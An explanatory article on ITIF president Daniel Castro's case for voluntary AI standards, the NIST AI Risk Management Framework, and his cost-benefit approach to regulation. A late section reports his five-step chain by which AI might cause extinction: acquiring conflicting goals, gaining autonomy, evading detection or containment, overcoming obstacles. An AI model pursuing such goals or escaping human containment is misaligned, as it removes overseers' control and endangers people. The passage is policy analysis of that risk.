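# Daniel Castro on Voluntary AI Standards and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

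## Who is Daniel Castro, and what is the NIST framework?

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy. He argues that governments should deal with artificial intelligence first through technical standards, voluntary frameworks and existing laws, and should add binding rules only where there is evidence of harm and the benefits justify the costs. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test method, for example for accuracy or security, that developers can use to build systems and buyers can use to compare them. Much of this debate concerns the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), guidance published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency.

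Castro joined ITIF in 2007 and succeeded its founder, Robert Atkinson, as president on 4 May 2026. In its announcement, ITIF described him as a former vice president and former director of its Center for Data Innovation (the Center). According to his ITIF profile, *Daniel Castro*, he also founded the Center, and the profile still lists him as its director. He came to AI policy from information security, in which he holds a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon University. He built security training simulations at the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, then audited federal agencies' IT security for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress.

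Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. Its stated mission is to develop and promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity", so it is an advocate in these debates. Its work also covers trade, antitrust, broadband, clean energy and the life sciences.

### What NIST does

NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and measurement is still its main work. Its staff have tested fingerprint identification systems since the 1960s and now also test face and speaker recognition. For AI more broadly, they develop metrics and test data, run comparative evaluations and help to write technical standards. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, described all this to two congressional subcommittees. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Tabassi called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" and said it relies on partnerships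 with companies, universities and other bodies.

Congress has given NIST powers to study, advise and cooperate on AI, but not to order companies to do anything. The federal statute on its AI work, which GovInfo reproduces, directs the agency to advance measurement science, help develop "voluntary consensus standards" and enter into contracts and research agreements. A company that ignores NIST's AI guidance therefore breaks no NIST rule and faces no NIST penalty. Others can still give the guidance legal weight, and Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures that point companies towards the AI RMF.

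### How the framework came about

The AI RMF began with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress specified that the framework be voluntary. The relevant passage, in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems".

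NIST began work on the framework in late July 2021 with a request for information, a formal invitation for the public to submit evidence and opinions. NIST (2021) later extended the deadline from 19 August to 15 September. It held a workshop in October and published a concept paper in December, according to a note from the law firm Wiley, *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST released the first full draft on 17 March 2022, along with a separate publication on bias in AI. It released the second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2022), on 18 August.

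NIST published the finished framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the statutory deadline. By then it had received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. MeriTalk reported that the Republican chairman of the House science committee and its senior Democrat both praised the framework at the launch.

### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system.

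| Characteristic | Meaning in plain words |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does the job it is for, and goes on doing it under the expected conditions |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It resists unauthorised access, and it withstands or recovers from attacks and unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results |
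| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached a decision and what its output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Those responsible look for and deal with discrimination, including bias that nobody intended |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are scarce. Analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but the organisation still has to decide how to resolve it.

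The second part, which NIST calls the Core, groups the practical work under four functions:

- Govern: set up the policies, responsibilities and training for managing AI risk.
- Map: describe the system, its purpose, its setting and the people it may affect.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide what to do about the risks, and act.

The Govern function applies across the other three. The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. NIST says they are not a checklist, and an organisation may choose the ones that suit its needs and resources.

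### A worked example: screening job applications

Suppose a retailer wants to use an AI system to sort applications for jobs in its shops. The system scores every application, and recruiters read only the ones it selects.

Under Govern, the retailer makes a senior executive responsible for the system. Its lawyers record which employment laws apply, and its managers plan how to retire the system if it goes wrong. If a vendor supplied the software, the retailer also needs a policy on the risks that come with it.

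Under Map, staff write down what the system is for and whom it could harm. The obvious harm is that a qualified applicant never reaches a recruiter, and staff estimate how likely that is and how much it matters. Subcategory MAP 1.5 calls for the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, meaning the risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The retailer decides that neither sex's selection rate may fall below 85% of the other's.

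Under Measure, staff run the system on 1,000 past applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It selects 180 of the men and 84 of the women.

- Men: 180 ÷ 600 = 30%
- Women: 84 ÷ 400 = 21%
- Ratio of the two rates: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

If the system had selected women at the same rate as men, 120 women would have got through, 36 more than did. The subcategory on fairness, MEASURE 2.11, calls for evaluating fairness and bias and recording the results. The retailer has now done both for this comparison. The ratio of 0.70 is below the retailer's own minimum of 0.85, but MEASURE 2.11 sets no numerical threshold.

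Comparing selection rates also does not show whether the selected applicants would be good at the job. That is a question of validity, and the retailer would need separate evidence to answer it. NIST adds that a system with fairly balanced results across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. For example, an applicant who could not complete the online form would not be counted among the 1,000.

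Under Manage, the retailer decides whether to go ahead. NIST lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The retailer chooses to mitigate the risk and has the system retrained. On the same applications, the new version selects 168 men (28%) and 100 women (25%), a ratio of about 0.89, which is within the limit. The retailer puts the system into use, records the remaining risk, monitors the results, gives rejected applicants a way to appeal and keeps a way to switch the system off.

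Suppose a competitor has the same software and test results, but its managers wrote down a limit of 0.65. The first version scores 0.70, so it passes and they use it unchanged. They too have set a tolerance, run the test, recorded the result and made a decision, so both companies can truthfully say they followed the AI RMF.

This is by design. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on context and use. It wants people to apply judgement when they choose metrics and thresholds. It also tells organisations to follow existing regulations on risk, so the competitor could still be in trouble, whatever its own risk tolerance. As Tabassi noted, some forms of discrimination may violate federal civil rights laws. A trade body could also write a "profile", a version of the framework for one setting, and put a number in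 it. NIST (2025) lists hiring as an example of such a setting.

The 2023 text comes closest to setting a limit in its passage on unacceptable risk. NIST says that development and deployment should stop if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. That is strong language for a voluntary document, but each company decides for itself whether its risks are that serious and when they are under control. NIST also concedes that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk and that using the framework will not by itself give a company the right incentives. It left for future evaluation whether the AI RMF makes systems more trustworthy. Wide adoption would therefore show that companies find the framework useful or acceptable, but it would not show that their systems are safer.

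### Soft law, hard law and two kinds of rule

The AI RMF is soft law, which sets expectations without legal force through instruments such as codes of practice, company commitments and voluntary frameworks. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that an authority can enforce through penalties or in court.

Hard law can include both performance rules and process rules. A performance rule sets the result that a system must achieve and leaves the method to the firm. A process rule prescribes the steps that a firm must take, whatever the result. A law that banned screening systems with a selection ratio below 0.85 would be a performance rule. A law that required an annual bias test but no particular score would be a process rule.

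NIST calls its subcategories "outcomes", but most of them describe steps an organisation has taken, such as documenting a risk, assigning a role or running a test. A few concern how well the system works. One calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, but here too the company sets the tolerance. A legislature that made the AI RMF compulsory as it stands would mostly be enacting process rules.

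### Which version is current

Version 1.0 of the framework, from January 2023, is still the current text. NIST has been revising it, and in August 2026 a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary*, the web edition of the framework's opening pages, described the new version as in progress. NIST originally planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House told it in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

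The instruction plainly affects at least one part of the 2023 text, a category under Govern that deals with diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. Its effect on the fairness characteristic, and so on the test in the retailer example, is harder to predict. NIST's summary of the instruction does not mention fairness or bias.

In the meantime, NIST has supplemented version 1.0 without changing it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a profile that will advise critical infrastructure operators.

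### The testing body and its three names

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads the AI RMF, which is management guidance for organisations of any size in any sector. The framework is easy to confuse with the work of another NIST body, which tests what particular advanced AI models can do, with an emphasis on national security.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was originally the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025, and NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the centre would stay within the agency. Lutnick called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of his statement, which appears on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page.

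The third name followed an executive order of September 2026, in which President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using "AI" in December. NIST has partly adopted the new term. Its website now has a page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but an assessment of a Chinese model on that page still uses the name CAISI. The AI RMF has kept its title and appears under it in NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last edited on 30 September 2026.

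The centre still works largely by agreement under its newest name. NIST tasks it with making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Control over the centre may be shifting towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there to work under the president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director.

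## What does Castro want from technical standards and from NIST?

Castro's fullest statement on AI standards dates from May 2019, more than three years before NIST finished the AI RMF. NIST published a request for information about AI standards on 1 May, and nine days later Castro and Joshua New, a senior policy analyst at the Center, replied with a short letter to Tabassi. They asked NIST to refocus the discussion on technical standards and to strengthen American leadership in developing them (Center for Data Innovation, 2019).

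### Technical standards and oversight

Castro and New thought the phrase "AI standards" was causing confusion because people used it for both technical standards and the oversight of AI systems. They accepted that oversight is important, but complained that policymakers gave it most of their attention and gave too little to the technical work that oversight depends on.

They defined technical standards broadly, to include accuracy, security, reliability, interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) and even ethics. On ethics, they pointed to the engineering association IEEE, which was developing standards for transparency and privacy.

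The letter describes two main uses for standards, which are guiding developers and letting others compare systems. For example, a government department could check whether a product meets accessibility and security standards before buying it, and a maker of self-driving cars could use accuracy and reliability standards to confirm that its vehicles perform as expected.

### A legal duty that nobody can measure

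The letter's main example is transparency. The law may require some decisions, such as a court's, to be transparent. Castro and New argued that without a standard for defining and measuring algorithmic transparency, it can be very hard to judge objectively whether an AI system meets that requirement, or meets it better than a similar system. They added that this uncertainty discourages people from adopting the technology.

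Suppose a court is choosing between two systems that estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing. One vendor publishes its source code, which few defendants could read. The other keeps its code secret but tells each defendant which five facts most affected the score. If the law requires only that the system be "transparent", the court could defend either choice, and a defendant could challenge either.

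A standard would help, but someone would first have to decide what it should measure. The first system does better if transparency means that an outside expert can reproduce the score, while the second does better if it means that defendants can understand what counted against them. Engineers can design a good test for either definition, but measurements cannot settle which one the law should protect, and the letter does not address this problem.

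Omaar, a colleague of Castro's at the Center, came closer to it five years later. In *Comments to NIST on Developing AI Standards and International Engagement*, Omaar, Prabhakar and Cory (2024) recommended that NIST work with other federal agencies on clear policy objectives for safety and trust in each agency's field. Those objectives would then guide NIST's technical standards. In the court example, officials responsible for the justice system would say whom transparency is meant to serve, and NIST would work out how to test for it.

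### A precondition for oversight

Castro and New wrote that effective oversight "will hinge on robust, widely adopted technical standards". They argued that if policymakers rushed to write rules without the necessary scientific understanding, the rules would be "arbitrary and ineffective". The court example shows how that could happen, because a regulator with no agreed measure of transparency has to pick a requirement without good grounds and cannot reliably tell who has met it.

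This makes standards a precondition for effective oversight, but it doesn't imply that they can replace it. Castro and New wanted NIST to do the technical work first so that "any future oversight" could reduce risk without holding back useful applications. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still want a strict AI law once the tests are ready.

Castro and New also did not argue in the letter that standards must stay voluntary, and they never used the word "voluntary." They wanted companies to adopt standards widely but did not discuss whether a government should ever require them to. A law requiring companies to follow a well-tested standard would therefore not contradict the letter.

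The argument is convincing for a duty to be accurate, fair or transparent, because a regulator has to measure those qualities. It is less convincing for a ban on a particular use of AI, or for a duty to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot, because an inspector can check compliance with little new science. Castro and New allowed for exceptions when they wrote that standards are "often" a prerequisite for oversight, though they dropped that qualification later in the letter.

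They also gave no test for deciding when the science is good enough, so an opponent of regulation could cite the letter at almost any time as a reason to delay. The wait could be long, because in January 2023 NIST still found no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk.

### China and the WAPI standard

The second request in the letter concerned international competition. Castro and New wrote that China had a history of using its national standards as trade barriers. Their example was WAPI, an encryption standard for wireless networks. In 2003 China required all wireless devices to support WAPI, which was incompatible with the encryption standards used in other countries. Foreign manufacturers would therefore have had to adapt their products for the Chinese market.

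They said that by 2019 China had turned to gaining influence inside international standards bodies, and they warned that it might use that influence to shape AI standards in ways that disadvantage non-Chinese firms. The letter gives no example of this happening with an AI standard, so the warning rests on China's earlier conduct and its growing involvement in those bodies.

Castro and New wanted the US government to keep a strong presence in those bodies and to promote standards that give no country an unfair advantage. In 2024, Omaar and colleagues also asked NIST to press for more American representation and to coordinate better with US standards attachés, the officials abroad who follow this work.

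The WAPI case also complicates the first argument in Castro and New's letter, that technical standards give oversight a sound scientific basis. A government can write a standard to protect its own industry, so it matters who writes a standard, as well as whether one exists.

### What Castro has said about the AI RMF

Castro appears to have said very little about the framework itself. His clearest direct link to it is a panel at NIST's third and last workshop before publication. The agenda from NIST (2022) lists him first for a 50-minute session called "Managing AI Risks" on 19 October 2022, and ITIF's *Building the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) says he moderated it. Panellists from Workday, Indeed, Accenture and New York University discussed how practitioners manage AI risks and where the framework could fill gaps. Castro's role shows that he took part in the process, but not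 what he thought of the draft.

NIST also published the written comments it received, and neither ITIF nor the Center is among the submitters in these lists:

- NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which has 106 entries from the 2021 consultation
- NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022)
- NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*

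They are also missing from the comments NIST received in 2024 on the framework's generative AI profile. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that a reader could easily mistake for ITIF, appears in all four lists.

*Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023) does not mention the AI RMF in its main text, though it covers the European Union's AI Act and the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". The report, which advises policymakers, came out on 8 February 2023, 13 days after NIST published the framework. Castro may have finished most of the text before then, but he still had an obvious opportunity to discuss the framework, because NIST had released two full drafts in 2022 and he had chaired a panel about the second one.

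The main text mentions NIST once, where Castro advises regulators to seek "independent and objective" technical expertise. His example is NIST's technical reviews of the accuracy of facial recognition and other biometric systems. He wrote that such reviews can help regulators base their rules on trustworthy assessments.

NIST has the same role here as in the 2019 letter. It measures how well systems work, and regulators use the results. A facial recognition test produces error rates that a regulator can compare across vendors. But a regulator who knows that a company follows the AI RMF still knows little about how well its system performs, as the example of the two retailers showed.

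This difference might explain why Castro chose the tests as his example. His report favours voluntary measures in general and does not criticise the framework, so the omission does not imply disapproval.

### What Omaar has said for the Center

Most of what the Center has said about the framework came from Omaar. She was also involved in its development. The agenda for the second workshop (NIST, 2022) lists her as moderator of the opening panel on 29 March 2022, which was about how to frame AI risk and who the framework was for.

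Omaar's clearest endorsement came in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction*, she welcomed the order for giving industry "long-awaited guidance for AI oversight". Her first example was its advice that technology companies adhere to the AI RMF. She also cautioned that the order called for new standards in areas where researchers had no simple solutions yet. Castro and New had raised a similar concern in 2019.

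Omaar went further in March 2024, after the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency in the Commerce Department, called for independent audits of AI systems. In a statement quoted in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she said that policymakers "should instead rely on voluntary frameworks", which she considered more adaptable and more effective. Omaar was calling for voluntary frameworks in place of regulation, which the 2019 letter does not do. Castro made a more qualified comparison in 2023, when he wrote that soft law approaches are "often superior" to hard law.

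In September 2024 the Center commented on NIST's draft guidelines for preventing the misuse of foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI, had written the draft, and its title described the models as "dual-use" because they can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. Omaar, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, praised the institute's work and recommended four changes:

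1. Separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots.
2. Cover systems in which several AI agents work together, because misuse can spread from one agent to the next.
3. Add a mechanism for reporting incidents, so that the institute can track misuse after a model is in use.
4. Adapt the guidelines to both closed and open-source models.

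The last recommendation reflects that developers have different degrees of control over their models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it largely loses that control if it releases the model for anyone to download. The same guideline may therefore be easy for one developer to follow and impossible for another.

These comments would have made the guidance longer and more detailed, and those on multi-agent systems and incident reporting would have added to what NIST asked developers to consider. The Center was therefore willing to support more demanding safety guidance, at least when companies had no legal duty to follow it. Omaar later took a similar position in a statement that Senator Young's office published when the Future of AI Innovation Act returned to Congress. She supported the bill partly because it would establish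 voluntary standards and safety mechanisms.

Castro was director of the Center when Omaar made the 2023 and 2024 statements, and nothing suggests that he disagreed with them. But they are better evidence of the Center's position than of his own reasoning.

### Castro's support for CAISSI

Castro wrote about NIST under his own name again on 16 November 2026, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. He described two alliances that might form in Congress. In the first, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could unite to restrict AI, for example by pausing its development or stopping the construction of data centres. Castro accepted that some of their proposals might address legitimate concerns, but thought the agenda as a whole could hold back American companies and limit AI's economic benefits. He preferred the second, an alliance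 of pragmatists from both parties who would combine "sensible safeguards" with policies to speed up the use of AI.

His suggested safeguards include more federal investment in AI safety research, support for CAISSI, environmental performance standards, and protections to make data centre operators pay their fair share of electricity costs. Safety research and model testing fit Castro and New's 2019 argument, since they could supply the technical knowledge that the two thought oversight lacked. Castro did not say in this passage how much the government should spend, or whether developers should remain free to refuse CAISSI's tests.

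CAISSI's current role fits less well with two of his earlier positions. In 2019 he and New wanted standards that gave no country an unfair advantage, but NIST now lists helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among CAISSI's tasks. In 2023 he valued NIST's tests as a source of independent expertise. Eight days before his article appeared, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Castro's endorsement of CAISSI, which is part of one sentence, addresses neither point.

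## Why does Castro prefer voluntary measures to new binding rules?

Castro prefers voluntary measures because of his view about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. He set out that view in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which ITIF published in February 2019, three months before the letter to NIST. He wrote it with Michael McLaughlin, then a research assistant at ITIF.

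### The burden of proof

Castro and McLaughlin defined the precautionary principle as the idea that people who propose a technology that may harm the public or the environment must prove that it will not, and that governments should limit its use until someone does. They thought this made sense for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic. In most other fields, they argued, the principle does more harm than good because it leads people to plan around hypothetical worst cases.

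Their alternative, the innovation principle, is based on the assumption that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. New technology can therefore go ahead by default, and whoever wants to restrict it has to make the case. Castro and McLaughlin set two conditions for a new regulation. There must be a reasonable expectation that other forces, such as markets, existing law and lawsuits by injured people, will not be enough, and the potential harm must be more than minor.

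A regulator could meet both conditions before any harm occurred. Yet in the report's summary, Castro and McLaughlin advised policymakers to wait and craft solutions for specific problems "if they occur". They did not reconcile this advice with the two conditions, and the inconsistency matters most for irreversible harms.

Most of the report describes ten ways in which precaution holds AI back. New York, for example, required the state police to supervise every road test of a driverless car and made the companies pay for the escort, and very little testing took place there. Castro and McLaughlin considered California's approach more logical. Starting in 2014, the state required a driver behind the wheel during tests, then allowed fully driverless cars in 2018 as the technology improved.

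As a medical example, Castro and McLaughlin cite Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the health data of 700,000 patients. It predicts diseases such as schizophrenia, which doctors struggle to foresee, but its developers find it hard to tell why it made a particular prediction. A law that allowed only explainable systems would push hospitals towards simpler and less accurate ones. They wanted operators to check a system's accuracy against what happens to patients.

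In Illinois, companies need written consent before they capture a fingerprint or face scan. Nest left face recognition out of a doorbell it sold there, and Google blocked an app that matched users' faces to paintings.

These cases show that precaution has drawbacks, but they are weaker evidence that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Castro and McLaughlin counted the products that people in Illinois lost, but did not estimate what the consent rule was worth to people who did not want a company to keep a scan of their face.

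Precaution also has a milder form. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir objected that some American and British policymakers were treating precaution as Luddism. They described the principle as considering possible future harms and acting before full certainty. A government could do that by requiring companies to report incidents, without requiring proof that a product is safe. Much of the 2019 argument is about the stricter version and is weaker against this one.

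### Soft law and speed

In his 2023 report on ten principles for AI regulation, Castro wrote that regulation is "a means, not an end" and that policymakers should always explore other options first. He preferred voluntary measures mainly because he thought the private sector can typically write, implement and update rules faster than legislators and regulators can. A legislature has to pass a statute, an agency may then have to write detailed regulations, and any correction can require the same steps again, whereas an industry group can change its code as soon as its members agree. Because AI changes quickly, Castro thought this flexibility would let industry respond promptly to new threats.

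The AI RMF took NIST 18 months, so it is a poor example of that speed. But Castro's claim was about rules that the private sector writes, and he qualified it with "typically" and "often". A bigger difficulty is that an industry group able to tighten its code in a month can loosen it just as quickly.

### Performance, sectors, existing law and costs

The other principles are for policymakers who have decided they do need a regulation. Castro wanted them to regulate performance and leave the process to the firm. In lending, for example, a process rule would require lenders to train their credit scoring models on diverse data, while a performance rule would require them to validate that the models assess risk accurately across all the groups that discrimination law protects.

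Suppose a model predicts that 5% of borrowers in each of two groups will default. In the first group 5% do, but in the second only 3% do, so the model overstates the second group's risk by two-thirds and those borrowers pay too much for credit. A lender that used diverse data would still comply with the process rule. But it would violate the performance rule and have to correct the model, using any method it chose. Another lender that used narrower data but made accurate predictions would comply with the performance rule.

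Credit scoring is one of the easier cases because a lender can count defaults. A regulator would still have to decide how large an error to tolerate, and a lender sees defaults only among the applicants it accepted.

Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania broadly side with Castro, defending private standards against traditional regulation, but in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) they doubt that performance rules suit AI in general. They point out that a regulator can set a numerical limit on air pollution, whereas AI's risks vary widely and are often hard to measure simply. They add that small firms may not know how to meet a target without concrete guidance. Castro and New's 2019 request for better technical standards partly answers these objections, but until those standards exist, the performance rules Castro prefers will be hard to write for many uses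 of AI.

Castro also argued for regulating how each sector uses AI instead of regulating the technology itself. He compared AI to a knife, which regulators treat differently in a hospital, a kitchen and a factory. In his view, one set of rules for every AI system would be excessive in some sectors and too weak in others. Sector regulators already know their fields, as a transport regulator knows vehicles.

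Castro thought new rules were often unnecessary because existing laws already apply to AI. An employer must obey discrimination law whether a person or a computer chooses whom to hire, and a lender must obey fair lending law however it assesses credit. Castro wanted regulators to explain how they would enforce such laws for AI and to give companies guidance. Mueller and Yoo make a similar argument but concede that existing law is an imperfect fit and that courts adapt it slowly.

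Castro judges a proposed rule by whether its benefits outweigh its costs. He counted both the cost of compliance and indirect costs, such as lost productivity and products that never reach the market. In its impact assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission considered a hypothetical recruitment program and concluded that the right to non-discrimination prevails over lost economic activity. Castro objected that the program might reduce discrimination by judging candidates more objectively than people do. If so, keeping it off the market would harm the people the law is meant to protect. This is a good objection, though only testing can show whether a given program has this effect.

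### Which binding rules does he accept?

Castro accepts more binding law than his general preference might suggest:

- Safety rules for driverless cars. He and McLaughlin called these "completely legitimate" and wanted the federal road safety agency to enforce minimum performance standards.
- Penalties for companies and public bodies that cause harm with AI, which should rise with their negligence and the severity of the harm.
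- Existing laws on discrimination, product liability and worker safety, applied to AI as to anything else.
- Narrow rules for particular uses in particular sectors, such as the performance rule for lenders.

He may also accept mandatory audits in some cases. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises an article in which Castro opposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He instead recommended "strong oversight", with incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. The summary does not specify whether the law should require either.

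### Open models and added risk

The sector principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because it has no sector until somebody uses it. Castro addressed this problem in March 2024, when the NTIA asked about models with widely available weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, Castro (2024) opposed restrictions on developing or sharing such models and wanted any regulation to focus on specific high-risk uses.

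Castro asked officials to judge the risk that an open model adds, not its absolute risk. For example, a model that explains how to build a bomb may add little risk, because a search engine can find similar information. He argued that the government should focus on cases where open models make people significantly better at tasks that pose serious security risks. He saw no evidence that models above a certain computing threshold presented new risks requiring extraordinary treatment. He also supported NIST's research on testing and asked for work on memorisation, which occurs when a model repeats its training data word for word.

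Castro's main precedent was encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program stronger than US export rules allowed. The government investigated him and eventually dropped the case. Castro concluded that export limits hurt American users and businesses without keeping encryption from criminals. He expected the same of limits on AI models, particularly since the United States can do little about models that developers release abroad.

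The comparison with encryption works for enforcement, because a government cannot easily recall software once people have copied it. It works less well for the balance of risk, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as much as defenders. In September 2026 Castro wrote that the ability of leading models to find and exploit such flaws suggested an "urgent need" for a national programme of AI cyber defence. He wanted to strengthen defenders, as he had in 2024 when he argued for countermeasures close to the harmful behaviour.

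### Severe and irreversible harm

Waiting for evidence is a reasonable policy if society can repair the damage afterwards. Critics of the approach worry about harms too severe to repair, or too diffuse for anyone to notice in time. As an example of diffuse harm, Kolt (2024) describes how automated systems that talk to millions of people could subtly manipulate a society's values and even influence political outcomes. No single victim would have an obvious case to bring under existing law.

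Castro has directly addressed the most severe harm, human extinction. In 2019 he and McLaughlin called Elon Musk "completely wrong" to describe AI as a threat to civilisation. He gave a more careful answer in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published on 16 September 2026, responding to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

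Such estimates vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome, including 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Castro argued that no number has an empirical basis, because no AI system has ever set out to eliminate humanity and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a fuller version of the argument, also based on the lack of comparable past cases.

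Castro added that extinction would require a long chain of events:

1. AI becomes vastly more capable.
2. It acquires goals that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and resources to act on them.
4. People fail to detect or contain it.
5. It overcomes the remaining technical, institutional and physical obstacles.

He accepted that researchers had demonstrated pieces of this chain in controlled settings, but saw little evidence that the whole sequence would occur. The length of the chain does not by itself determine how likely it is, though. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance, compared with 59% if each step had a 90% chance. On Castro's own view, nobody has the data to choose between those figures.

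That uncertainty also makes his cost-benefit test hard to apply. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion a year and might prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If nobody can tell whether the reduction would be 0.01 points or a full point, the test can't determine whether the rule is worthwhile, and the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. For nuclear power, Castro and McLaughlin put that burden on the developer because the harm could be catastrophic.

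To reduce the uncertainty, Castro wanted governments and companies in 2026 to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, improve containment and monitoring, and study alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (how to understand their inner workings). He also argued that more capable AI could give safety researchers better tools, so holding it back could make AI less safe. This is a serious response to the charge of complacency, but it will satisfy critics only if the research identifies dangers before they cause harm.

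### Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Castro and Omaar welcomed them in a joint statement from the Center for Data Innovation. They repeated that soft law is faster to create and refine. They also wanted the administration to encourage its allies, especially the European Union, to follow the American lead and avoid laws such as the AI Act.

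The White House revised the commitments quickly. At first they covered only models more powerful than any in the industry. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. But the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, whereas Castro and Omaar were recommending the approach to Europe in place of a law.

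In their 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average across three indicators was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

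A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment on weights barely applies to them. A company with a high score might have done the same things without the commitments, so the score does not prove that they worked. The researchers stopped collecting information on 31 December 2024, so the scores do not cover later conduct.

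The clearest finding is that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises. This is a particular problem for soft law, which is enforced mainly through public pressure. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public progress report, perhaps after six months, both of which a government could request without passing a law.

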